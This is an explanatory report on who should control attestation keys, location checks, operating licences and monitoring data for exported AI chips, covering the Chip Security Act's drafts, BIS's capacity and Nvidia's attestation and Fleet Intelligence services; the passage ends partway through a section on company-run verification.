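# Who should control attestation, licensing and monitoring data for AI chips, and what happens if that control is compromised

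## What the regime consists of, and which powers someone must hold

An AI chip is a processor for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The most advanced ones, such as Nvidia's H100, are used by the thousand in data centres. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the restriction. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip once it is abroad. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

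Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still getting through.

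Several proposals would make the chips themselves supply the missing evidence. A chip would prove what it is, show roughly where it is or, in the most demanding version, need fresh permission to keep running. The immediate purpose is to detect smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) also sees a later use for the same tools in checking that states keep to an international agreement on AI. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering, would require some form of location tracking. The draft allows for inspections, signals from the chip, or a company's own report on its chips (a company attestation), according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

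Some person or body, here called the holder, must control the secret keys, servers and records that such a scheme needs. One scheme may have several holders.

### From the factory to the first attestation

The whole system depends on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to produce signatures, and other people can use the public key to check them but not to forge them.

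Each chip gets a device identity key at manufacture, a private key that should never leave the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a security module in the chip generates the private key and its matching public key, so even the factory need not see the private one. The chip maker then signs a certificate, a short file stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A verifier has no reason to believe the certificate without trusting the key that signed it, so another certificate authenticates the signing key. The chain ends in a root certificate, which the maker publishes and verifiers accept as their starting point, so anyone who holds the root's private key can make a fake chip look genuine.

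The chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts it up and controls the hardware. The maker signs each approved version with a firmware signing key, and a check called secure boot stops the chip from loading any version without that signature. An owner might still try to reinstall an older version with a known flaw, since the maker signed that one too. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest version number the chip will accept in memory where the number can only increase. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) reports that Nvidia's own description of the H100 includes secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation (declaring a key no longer valid).

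The chip enters a registry when its maker sells it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, suggests recording a serial number, the company that bought the chip and the country or site where it will run. Someone must then keep that record accurate whenever the chip is resold or scrapped. A smuggled chip that stays off the internet won't respond to checks, and an official will notice only with a list of the chips that should be responding. Avellar also points out that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on.

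Once the chip is running, a remote verifier can request an attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the software on it. The verifier sends a random number with the request. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short value that would change if a single byte of the code changed, and signs the fingerprint together with the random number. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, the certificate against the root, and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an owner from recording one good attestation and replaying it for years.

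This kind of attestation contains nothing about the owner's work, but a regime could require more information. O'Gara and colleagues describe signed counts of how much computation a chip has done, classification of a workload as AI training or something else, and checks on particular properties of a model or its training data. These would add to the monitoring data, which is everything the regime collects about chips in use. A recipient could infer a good deal about a company's business from that data.

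### The timed location check

An attestation establishes which chip is answering. A clock can establish how far away it is at most. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts timing. The chip signs the number with its device identity key and returns it. No signal can outrun light, so the elapsed time caps the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

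Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, and the signal has to go out and come back. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to this bound, including time the chip spends computing its signature.

An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical details. Each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest, because congestion can only lengthen a trip. Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine does it for them. That processor passes on messages the AI chip has signed, but it must not be able to sign them itself.

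An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, by delaying its replies or sending them on a detour, but not nearer. To make it look nearer, the owner would have to return the signed random number before the chip had received it, and nobody can guess the number in advance.

All this assumes that the identity key exists only inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracts the key can load it onto a second device in an approved country. The landmark then times the second device while the real chip works somewhere else. Because of this threat, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

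Anyone can slow a reply down, so a regulator has to decide how to treat slow ones. Suppose a chip is registered in Gdańsk, Poland, but is really in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave about 100 km away. A slow reply would pass a test of whether the timing is consistent with Gdańsk, but fail a test of whether the timing rules out Russia. IAPS favours the second test, with a hard time limit. The limit is demanding near a border, because 100 km allows a round trip of just one millisecond.

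Real networks are also far slower than light, and erratic. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Many designs therefore calibrate the landmarks by measuring how long messages take between places a known distance apart, then use the resulting curve to estimate the chip's distance. This gives tighter estimates but no longer guarantees a maximum distance. A smuggler who leases dark fibre, a private line free of congestion and detours, can return replies faster than the curve predicts, making the chip appear nearer than it is. IAPS roughly estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is little compared with the value of a large cluster of AI chips.

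A smuggler using dark fibre cannot beat the strict bound, which assumes signals travel at 200,000 km per second. One using radio or satellite links could, because those signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. A bound set at that higher speed is physically unbeatable, but it comes to 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply, and many honest chips would fail to prove where they are. After moderate experimentation with real ping times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Setting the threshold is therefore as much a policy decision as an engineering one, because whoever sets it chooses how many honest owners to inconvenience for each smuggler caught.

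The servers are cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The IAPS report estimated that a basic scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The figures do not agree, but a company, an auditor or a government office could afford either. A demonstration with H100s ran on servers from Google's cloud service.

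### Operating licences

Nothing described so far stops a chip from working. A chip that fails a location check keeps running, and somebody has to investigate. An operating licence can limit the chip itself, because the chip needs this signed permission to keep working at full capacity. (An export licence is a government permit to ship the chip.) CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes operating licences that either the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and compares them to the product licences that unlock proprietary software.

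In a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues divided the mechanism into three parts, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same division. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence left. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moving through memory, and the choice determines what kind of use the regime can single out. For example, heavy traffic between chips points to training or running a model across many of them, while energy shows only how hard the hardware is working. Throttling can also be selective: slowing a chip's links to its neighbours would leave it useful for small jobs but much less useful for training a large model.

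Petrie designed a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver. It meters clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because all AI chips can count them and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. The licence is a small file containing the number of cycles allowed, the chip's ID and a licence number, and the regulator signs it with a private key. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and checks that the chip ID matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance makes sense, and the signature is valid under the regulator's public key. The chip then records the licence as used, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. The example in Petrie's paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is six to eight days of continuous use on a chip running at 1.5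 to 2 billion cycles per second.

The chip ID prevents an owner from copying one licence to a thousand chips, and the licence number prevents reuse on the same chip. Hoarding is harder to prevent. An owner could save up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator grant new licences only after receiving attestations that the owner has used the old ones. That solves the problem but reduces privacy, because the regulator would learn how much each chip is used.

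Under this arrangement the regulator turns a chip off by withholding its licence, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits through the chip, each with its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Each circuit generates a one-time random number, accepts only a licence signed for that number, and blocks some essential function until it has one. Ten thousand circuits would take up about half a per cent of the area of an H100. A thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them.

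A chip that stops when it cannot reach the authority is fail-closed, and one that keeps running is fail-open. Licensed chips are fail-closed. Petrie would make each licence last for days, so that a broken network connection does not immediately halt a data centre. This grace period also limits the regulator, since nobody can recall a licence from an offline chip, and revocation takes effect only when the current licence runs out.

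### What exists today

Device identity keys, secure boot and attestation are already in products. CNAS reports that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. According to Transformer, Nvidia has said publicly that its GPUs can already gather the data for a location check. Current GPUs also track many of the quantities a meter would need. Licences that unlock hardware have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, which lets customers buy a licence to activate certain functions of an Intel chip.

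An operating licence for AI chips, a government registry of those chips, a landmark network for export enforcement and Petrie's embedded circuits all remain proposals. The largest technical gap is in protecting chips against their owners. Commercial security features mostly serve the person who has the chip, and their designers did not plan for a well-funded attacker who can take it to a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close that gap. Petrie thought a robust firmware-only version might take about six months to develop, if a government would accept weaker protection against physical tampering.

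### Eight separate powers

The steps above involve at least eight powers, which differ a great deal in what they let the holder learn and do. Debates about who should control such a regime tend to treat these powers as one.

| Power | What its holder learns | What its holder can make a chip do | Needed for location checks alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing device identities | Which genuine chips exist, and their public keys | Nothing, but can make a false chip pass as real | Yes; chip makers do it already |
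| Signing firmware | Nothing directly | Almost anything the hardware permits, once the firmware is installed | Only for ordinary updates |
| Receiving attestations | Identity and software version, plus any usage measures the rules add | Nothing | Yes, for identity |
| Running landmark servers | When a chip is online, its network address and its rough distance | Nothing, but can misreport timings | Yes |
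| Keeping the registry | Who has each chip and where it should be | Nothing, but a false entry can hide a missing chip or cast suspicion on an owner | Yes; the country may be enough |
| Issuing licences | Which chips seek renewal, and whatever the application form asks | Keep running, or halt when the allowance ends | No |
| Setting the rules | Only what the other holders pass on | Nothing directly; directs the other holders | Yes, for permitted places and time limits |
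| Revoking | Which keys, firmware versions or licences are no longer good | Lose its proof of identity, reject old firmware, or halt for want of a licence | Only for compromised identity keys |

Different bodies could hold different powers. Avellar names BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS as candidates to carry out the checks, although no accreditation system exists yet. Petrie would split licensing, with a regulator deciding on applications and signing the licences, because a chip maker has a conflict of interest, and the maker distributing them from servers it already runs. The maker could then hold up a licence but not create one. Each licence might also need signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two thirds.

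A regime that only checks locations has far fewer powers to assign. Chip makers already issue identities and sign firmware, and would continue to. The new work is timing the pings, checking the signatures and keeping a list of chips and the country where each belongs. One exporter could do all of this for its own sales, and none of it lets anyone stop a chip. The Chip Security Act stays within these limits, if its supporters describe it correctly. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means disabling a chip outside a permitted area). Licensing adds the power to issue permissions, rules about who qualifies for them, and a form of revocation that ends with the chip halted. It also needs fuller attestations,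 because the issuer must know which firmware a chip is running and whether the owner has been hoarding licences.

Bodies that hold separate powers may still depend on one another. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip manufacturer signs the firmware. The manufacturer could therefore sign a version with a different public key or no licence check, and the regulator's private key would have no effect on any chip that loaded it. A statute that gave licensing to a regulator but left firmware with the manufacturer would depend on the manufacturer's good faith and the security of its signing key.

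The 2025 design removes that dependence by wiring the public key into the chip's circuits, so firmware updates cannot change it. This makes the choice of licensing authority hard to undo. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key does not compromise every chip, but each batch's key is still fixed for as long as the chips last. If a legislature later moved licensing to another agency, the old agency would have to hand over its private key so that the new one could license chips already sold.

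## A national regulator as the holder

A government can order the other parties to cooperate. Any scheme for tracking chips needs information from people who may prefer not to give it, including resellers, data centre owners and the chip maker's own sales staff. A private operator gets that information by contract, and loses access to it when the chip passes to someone who hasn't signed one. A regulator can demand it from each new owner and penalise firms that lie. In the United States, BIS already decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, so it could use location checks to see whether buyers are keeping to its terms. It has less power over foreign firms than over American ones, but it can cut them off from future shipments.

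A regulator is also better placed to work out why a check failed. If a chip in Malaysia stops responding, someone may have shipped it to China, a cable may have broken, or the owner may have switched the machine off. Telling these apart takes customs data, company ownership records and sometimes classified intelligence, most of which the operator of a landmark server will never see. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, took part in efforts to smuggle Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A failed ping can at most prompt an investigation like this one, in which prosecutors can compel testimony and documents.

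Megaspeed was also an Nvidia customer. A chip maker that reports a large customer's missing chips may lose the customer and invite questions about its own compliance. A regulator earns nothing from the sale, which is probably the best reason to prefer it as the holder.

BIS still faces commercial pressure. It belongs to a department that also promotes American exports, and it takes direction from the president. In 2025, Nvidia led lobbying to remove an earlier export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill, and The Business Times reports that the White House backed the effort. Under that kind of direction, BIS could be lenient about missing chips for the sake of trade policy.

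The last argument for a regulator is accountability. Congress can question BIS officials, cut their budget or rewrite their powers, and people the agency harms may be able to sue. No legislature has comparable control over a company's security department. These checks mostly serve Americans, though. The owner of a data centre in Poland or the Gulf has no vote in a US election, and would have to rely on its own government to object if the US government misused the system.

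### A regulator that renews licences

The 2024 CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew a chip's operating licence. If a regulator such as BIS did it, the agency could stop a smuggled chip from working by declining to renew its licence, even in a country where the agency has no staff and the local police will not help.

The drawback is that honest owners come to depend on the agency's daily work. In Petrie's example a licence lasts about a week, so a regulator responsible for a million chips would have to issue about 140,000 renewals a day. Officials could not consider each one, so software would approve nearly all of them, and people would write the rules and handle the exceptions. The regulator's signing key would also be in constant use, which makes it harder to protect than a key that stays in a vault. Licences lasting 90 days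 would cut the work to about 11,000 renewals a day, but a smuggler could then use a stolen chip for up to three months.

If the regulator's licensing system went down for longer than the licences last, chips would stop working even if their owners had followed the rules. A manufacturer's system could also go down, but its customers could claim damages under their contracts. It is much harder to sue a government for lost computing time.

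Congress has never come close to requiring operating licences. Its nearest step was a study proposed in the first version of the Chip Security Act.

### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require location verification on every covered AI chip before export. Export licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The Secretary would also study further features for later chips, including ways to verify workloads and to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally. If the Secretary found any of these features appropriate,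 the department would have to require them within two years.

In the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, location verification had become one option among several. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do such tracking, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word.

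Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee version for extending the deadline for the main requirement from 180 days to a year. Rehman also objects that the on-site audits it allowed were only "periodic", which would let an owner who knew the schedule move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, would make the visits random or give very little notice, as nuclear inspectors do. The smuggler in Malaysia installed 2,400 chips to satisfy inspectors and shipped them afterwards, which suggests that the criticism of the audits is right.

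In June 2026, Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It kept the one-year deadline and the periodic audits. The committee version would have required tracking "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment would require it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress. The Secretary would therefore set the limits of this duty by writing the recommendations.

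| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | Some mechanism, not necessarily electronic, for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |
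| Who must supply data for the record, if asked | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
| Topics for further study | Tampering, workload verification, altering illegally acquired chips, and anything else appropriate | Tampering, and anything else appropriate |
| Further features the Secretary finds appropriate | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them |
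| Waiver | None | Yes, after notice to Congress |

The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, so the vote is a poor measure of support for chip tracking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that month on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether the Chip Security Act would be one of them.

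Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three measures in early December, and the combined text came out on 8 December as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, and some of its nine divisions deal with water projects and forests. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) describe the tracking measure as new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, and say the House might vote that week. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days.

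These reports show that the final bill includes chip tracking, but not that it uses the June wording. Negotiators had six months to change that wording, and a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that they had softened the MATCH Act, a companion measure. The next three parts cover only the June amendment, which is still the most detailed statement of how Congress might divide control.

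### What the June text would let Commerce do

The June amendment covers chips for data centres and allows four kinds of "chip security mechanism". The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of smuggling. Each mechanism would put a different party in charge of the evidence.

The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the site where the chips should be. The text does not specify who would carry it out, so the auditor could be a BIS officer, the exporter or a private firm.

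The second is a periodic company attestation that all the chips are accounted for. An American company could give one for itself or a foreign subsidiary, but must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. Any other entity, including a foreign company, could give one if the Secretary considers it reliable, and read literally, the condition about continuous control would not apply to it. Attestation would suit a large cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, and that company would hold almost all the evidence.

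The third is a ping through a "trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware. The fourth is anything else that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip, which would leave room for hardware fingerprinting or a method not yet invented. The amendment may not be read as requiring the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip, so the regime would have to work with the identity keys and security modules that chips already have.

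Commerce could therefore hold mainly information, without needing any cryptographic keys. The Secretary may verify the ownership and location of exported chips, and may keep a record of each one's location and current end user. To fill this record, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved with the chips at any stage from design to export. This power is stronger than in the May 2025 bill, which allowed such demands only of holders of export licences and other authorisations.

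The Secretary can decide whether the final rule will require companies to report failed checks. If it does, a company would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. The May 2025 bill made reports compulsory, but only when there was credible information that something was wrong. Under the June rule, a failed check would be enough, so BIS could hear about far more cases.

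The waiver would let the Secretary suspend any requirement of the Act. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and conclude that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have failed to deal with problems caused by a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding as written, but Congress would have no vote on the waiver, and the officials judging the burden on industry would also be responsible for tracking the chips.

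### Does the text ban kill switches?

In the clause on kill switches that CAIS Action Fund quotes, the June amendment provides that nobody may construe it "to direct the Secretary to" require features such as a kill switch or geofencing. The Act therefore does not oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one either. Whether the Secretary has that power depends on the Act's other provisions.

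Some of the amendment's provisions could support a kill switch. The Secretary may later require "enhanced" mechanisms, partly to improve compliance with export control law in general, and a chip that stops working in a forbidden country would arguably do that. The amendment also preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers, so Commerce could try to make a kill switch a condition of an export licence under existing law.

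Such a reading is harder to defend for the main requirement, which concerns mechanisms that verify whether a chip has been diverted, because a kill switch does not verify anything. The June draft also dropped the study of altering illegally acquired chips, which a judge might take as a sign that Congress did not want the feature. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a rule of vast economic importance, and a rule for disabling other people's data centres would probably count. A mandatory kill switch would therefore be legally risky under this text, but the text does not forbid one or stop a chip maker from adding one voluntarily.

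The same list excludes chips inside the United States in the same way, by saying that the amendment may not be read as directing the Secretary to apply its requirements to them. The rest of the text gives this exclusion more support, because the tracking requirement applies only to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The clause on the record is less specific. It refers to covered products and "each such product" without repeating that they must be abroad, although the clauses on either side of it concern exports. If Congress wants to keep American data centres out of a federal chip registry, it would be safer to say so explicitly.

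The exclusion also makes smuggling harder to detect. A smuggler can buy chips inside the United States and ship them out without a licence. If those chips are in no registry, nobody will notice when they leave.

### What the June text leaves undecided

Most of the questions about who controls the data would go to the Commerce Department, to settle by regulation:

- Who runs the landmark servers, and what makes one "trusted"? Nvidia, a cloud company, an auditor or BIS itself could all qualify.
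- How exact is a "location"? A country would be enough to detect most smuggling. A street address would tell a thief or a foreign military where to find the chips.
- Who is the "end user" of a chip in a rented data centre? It could be the company that owns the building, the cloud provider or the customer training a model.
- Who may see the record? The amendment does not settle whether intelligence agencies, the police, allied governments or the chip makers would have access.
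- How long does Commerce keep an entry after the owner has scrapped the chip?
- How does an owner correct a false entry, and does anything happen to its orders in the meantime?
- Who must learn of a breach? The amendment contains no duty to warn the companies or foreign governments whose data an intruder has taken.

The June amendment requires the Secretary to ask the public how companies should share information securely, and to propose how to apply the rules in countries whose laws keep data within their borders. The Secretary must also prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing enhanced mechanisms. These duties to consult and consider set no minimum standard for protecting the record.

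General federal law fills some of the gaps. For example, agencies must report a major security incident to Congress within seven days, but a data centre owner in Malaysia might not be told. The amendment would also apply a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that restricts public disclosure of information companies give to BIS. That would keep the record away from competitors and journalists but do less to limit its use within the government.

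Another borrowed section weakens the argument from accountability, because it exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal rules in court. A firm facing a civil penalty would still get a formal hearing, and companies could still bring constitutional claims. But a company that thought the tracking rule unreasonable, or the record inadequately secured, would struggle to get a judge to consider its complaint. The remaining oversight would come mainly from Congress, through the reports the amendment requires the Secretary to send. If legislators chose BIS because they expected courts to supervise it, they would need to remove this exemption for chip tracking or write a separate right of appeal.

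### Whether BIS could do the work

The June timetable is tight. Commerce would have 210 days to assess the possible mechanisms and report to Congress, 60 more to publish draft rules, and another 95 to consider public comments and issue the final rules. Outside groups have already done some of the analysis. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses the methods, their cost-effectiveness and what they would need in practice. But according to Shepardson and Freifeld, the December bill would also require the department to set up a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips at the same time. The June amendment authorised no money for any of the tracking work.

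Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to cover all controlled exports, not just chips. Even on the higher IAPS estimate, a landmark network would cost between 1 and 5 per cent of the 2026 figure.

Staff are the harder constraint. BIS posts export control officers abroad to check on shipments, and in 2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer spent all their time visiting data centres, at two a week, they would make about 100 visits a year and have no time to check other products or follow up on what they found. To carry out the audits in the June text with its own staff, BIS would need many more people in the countries where smugglers operate.

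Location checks would reduce the need for visits but create other work. IAPS thought it possible that more than half of chips that had not been smuggled would fail the strictest time limit. If they did, and every failure had to be reported, 500,000 exported chips would generate more than 250,000 reports to BIS. Most would come from large data centres, where one explanation could cover thousands of chips. A looser limit would produce fewer reports, and an agency short of investigators has a reason to choose it even if it misses more smugglers, because the agency must either pursue or ignore each unexplained report.

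The record would need a new kind of computer system. BIS's existing online portal, SNAP-R, receives licence applications from exporters. A chip registry would have to track each chip through resale, repair and disposal for years, accept reports from many companies in many countries, and keep out foreign intelligence services, which would want its list of the world's largest AI data centres. Buying the software would be easier than keeping the records accurate, because staff would have to follow up with resellers who forgot to report sales. If the registry were full of such errors, the regulator would accuse honest owners and miss smuggled chips.

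With too few inspectors and a one-year deadline, Commerce would find it easiest to accept company attestations wherever the law allows. The companies would then count the chips, keep the detailed records and be the first to decide whether anything was wrong. BIS would have the legal power to check their work, but its staffing would limit how often it did so.

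## The chip makers as the holders

Chip makers already have several of the powers a holder would need. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, certifies each chip's identity, signs its firmware and runs online services that check attestations. It built those services for customers who want proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered before they trust it with confidential data. Export enforcers would use the same proof to catch owners who have moved their chips, a use customers would welcome less.

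### How Nvidia vouches for a chip

Nvidia runs its own certificate system, called Device Identity Services. It lists two levels of intermediate certificates between the root certificate and each device. Intermediate certificates let a company keep the root's private key offline and use other keys for daily signing. If one of those keys leaks, the company can revoke its certificate without replacing the root. Nobody outside Nvidia can add a chip to this chain. For the separate security chips that guard the firmware in some of its systems, Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else, so a regulator that wanted its own root would need Nvidia's cooperation.

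Nvidia offers three services to anyone checking a chip. Its remote attestation service checks the chip's signed statement and returns a result. Its reference service supplies the fingerprints that genuine firmware and drivers should produce. Its revocation service confirms in real time whether a certificate is still valid. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, each query to the revocation service contains the certificate's identifier, so Nvidia can learn which device someone is checking and when.

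Customers can also do much of the work themselves. Nvidia describes a version of attestation that it manages, which it labels "Most Secure", a version that the customer manages, and a hybrid. A developer's outline on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the order of the steps. The customer's software generates a random number, the GPU returns signed fingerprints of its firmware and driver, and the software checks the certificates, the signature and the fingerprints. These checks depend on Nvidia to different degrees:

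| Check | What the customer needs | Contact with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | The chip's certificate, which comes from the chip | None |
| Does the certificate lead back to Nvidia's root? | A copy of the root certificate, which comes with the checking software | None after installation |
| Are the firmware and driver genuine? | Nvidia's signed reference values | One download per version could be enough, but Nvidia's own software fetches them during the check |
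| Has Nvidia revoked anything? | A current answer from the revocation service | Every time |

BIS or an auditor could therefore confirm a chip's identity without asking Nvidia, but would need Nvidia to find out whether a key was stolen last week. Nvidia lets customers send revocation queries to a different address, so a relay could hide who is asking, but the answer must still come from Nvidia. If Nvidia's revocation service went down, the verifier would have to either accept chips that Nvidia might have revoked or reject every chip until the service was restored.

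Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that customers can no longer use a revoked driver or piece of startup firmware and must change to another version. The customer's own checking software enforces this by failing the chip, but revocation does not switch the chip off, so an owner who never runs the check will not notice.

### Fleet Intelligence

Unlike these services, a newer Nvidia product, Fleet Intelligence, can report where a chip is. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install to monitor the use, configuration and errors of their GPUs. A small program called an agent runs on the computer that houses the GPUs and streams readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia publishes the agent's code, so customers can see what data it sends, but not what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

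According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer installs the agent, enrols it with a token from Nvidia's website, and sees the machine on a dashboard within about five minutes. The dashboard shows software versions, hardware details, an integrity check on the GPU, and graphs of utilisation, temperature and power. Nvidia's service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia also provides an offline mode, in which the agent writes its readings to local files. This suits a data centre with no internet connection but rules out a timed location check.

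The guide has customers sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, but a smuggler could assign false zones. Timing provides independent evidence. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which draws on a Reuters report, explains that the software estimates location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. This is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. If Nvidia calibrates its estimates against ordinary networks, however, the leased private lines that IAPS described might still produce a false location.

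Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence cannot stop or slow a chip. According to Converge Digest, the company has given assurances that the service only reads data, contains no kill switch or backdoor, and cannot change how a GPU is set up.

An opt-in tool has an obvious weakness against smugglers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out when the product appeared. Nvidia has since moved to require it for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity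 and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs at the time. Nvidia said it would also continue to check chips at customers' sites.

The requirement lets Nvidia compare the number of chips that report with the number it sold to a provider. If it sold 10,000 and only 7,600 report, it has a reason to ask about the rest. The smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in Malaysia to show inspectors would have had to explain why they later disappeared from the dashboard. But the rule covers only neoclouds that Nvidia knows about, not a shell company that poses as an ordinary business or a buyer who collects chips inside the United States and ships them out.

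### The case for company-run verification

CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues for leaving verification to companies, largely on practical grounds. Nvidia's chips can already prove their identity, and the company has secure channels for managing them. A software update could add location checks, and prototypes already run on H100s. A government agency would have to build or buy all this and would still depend on Nvidia's certificates.

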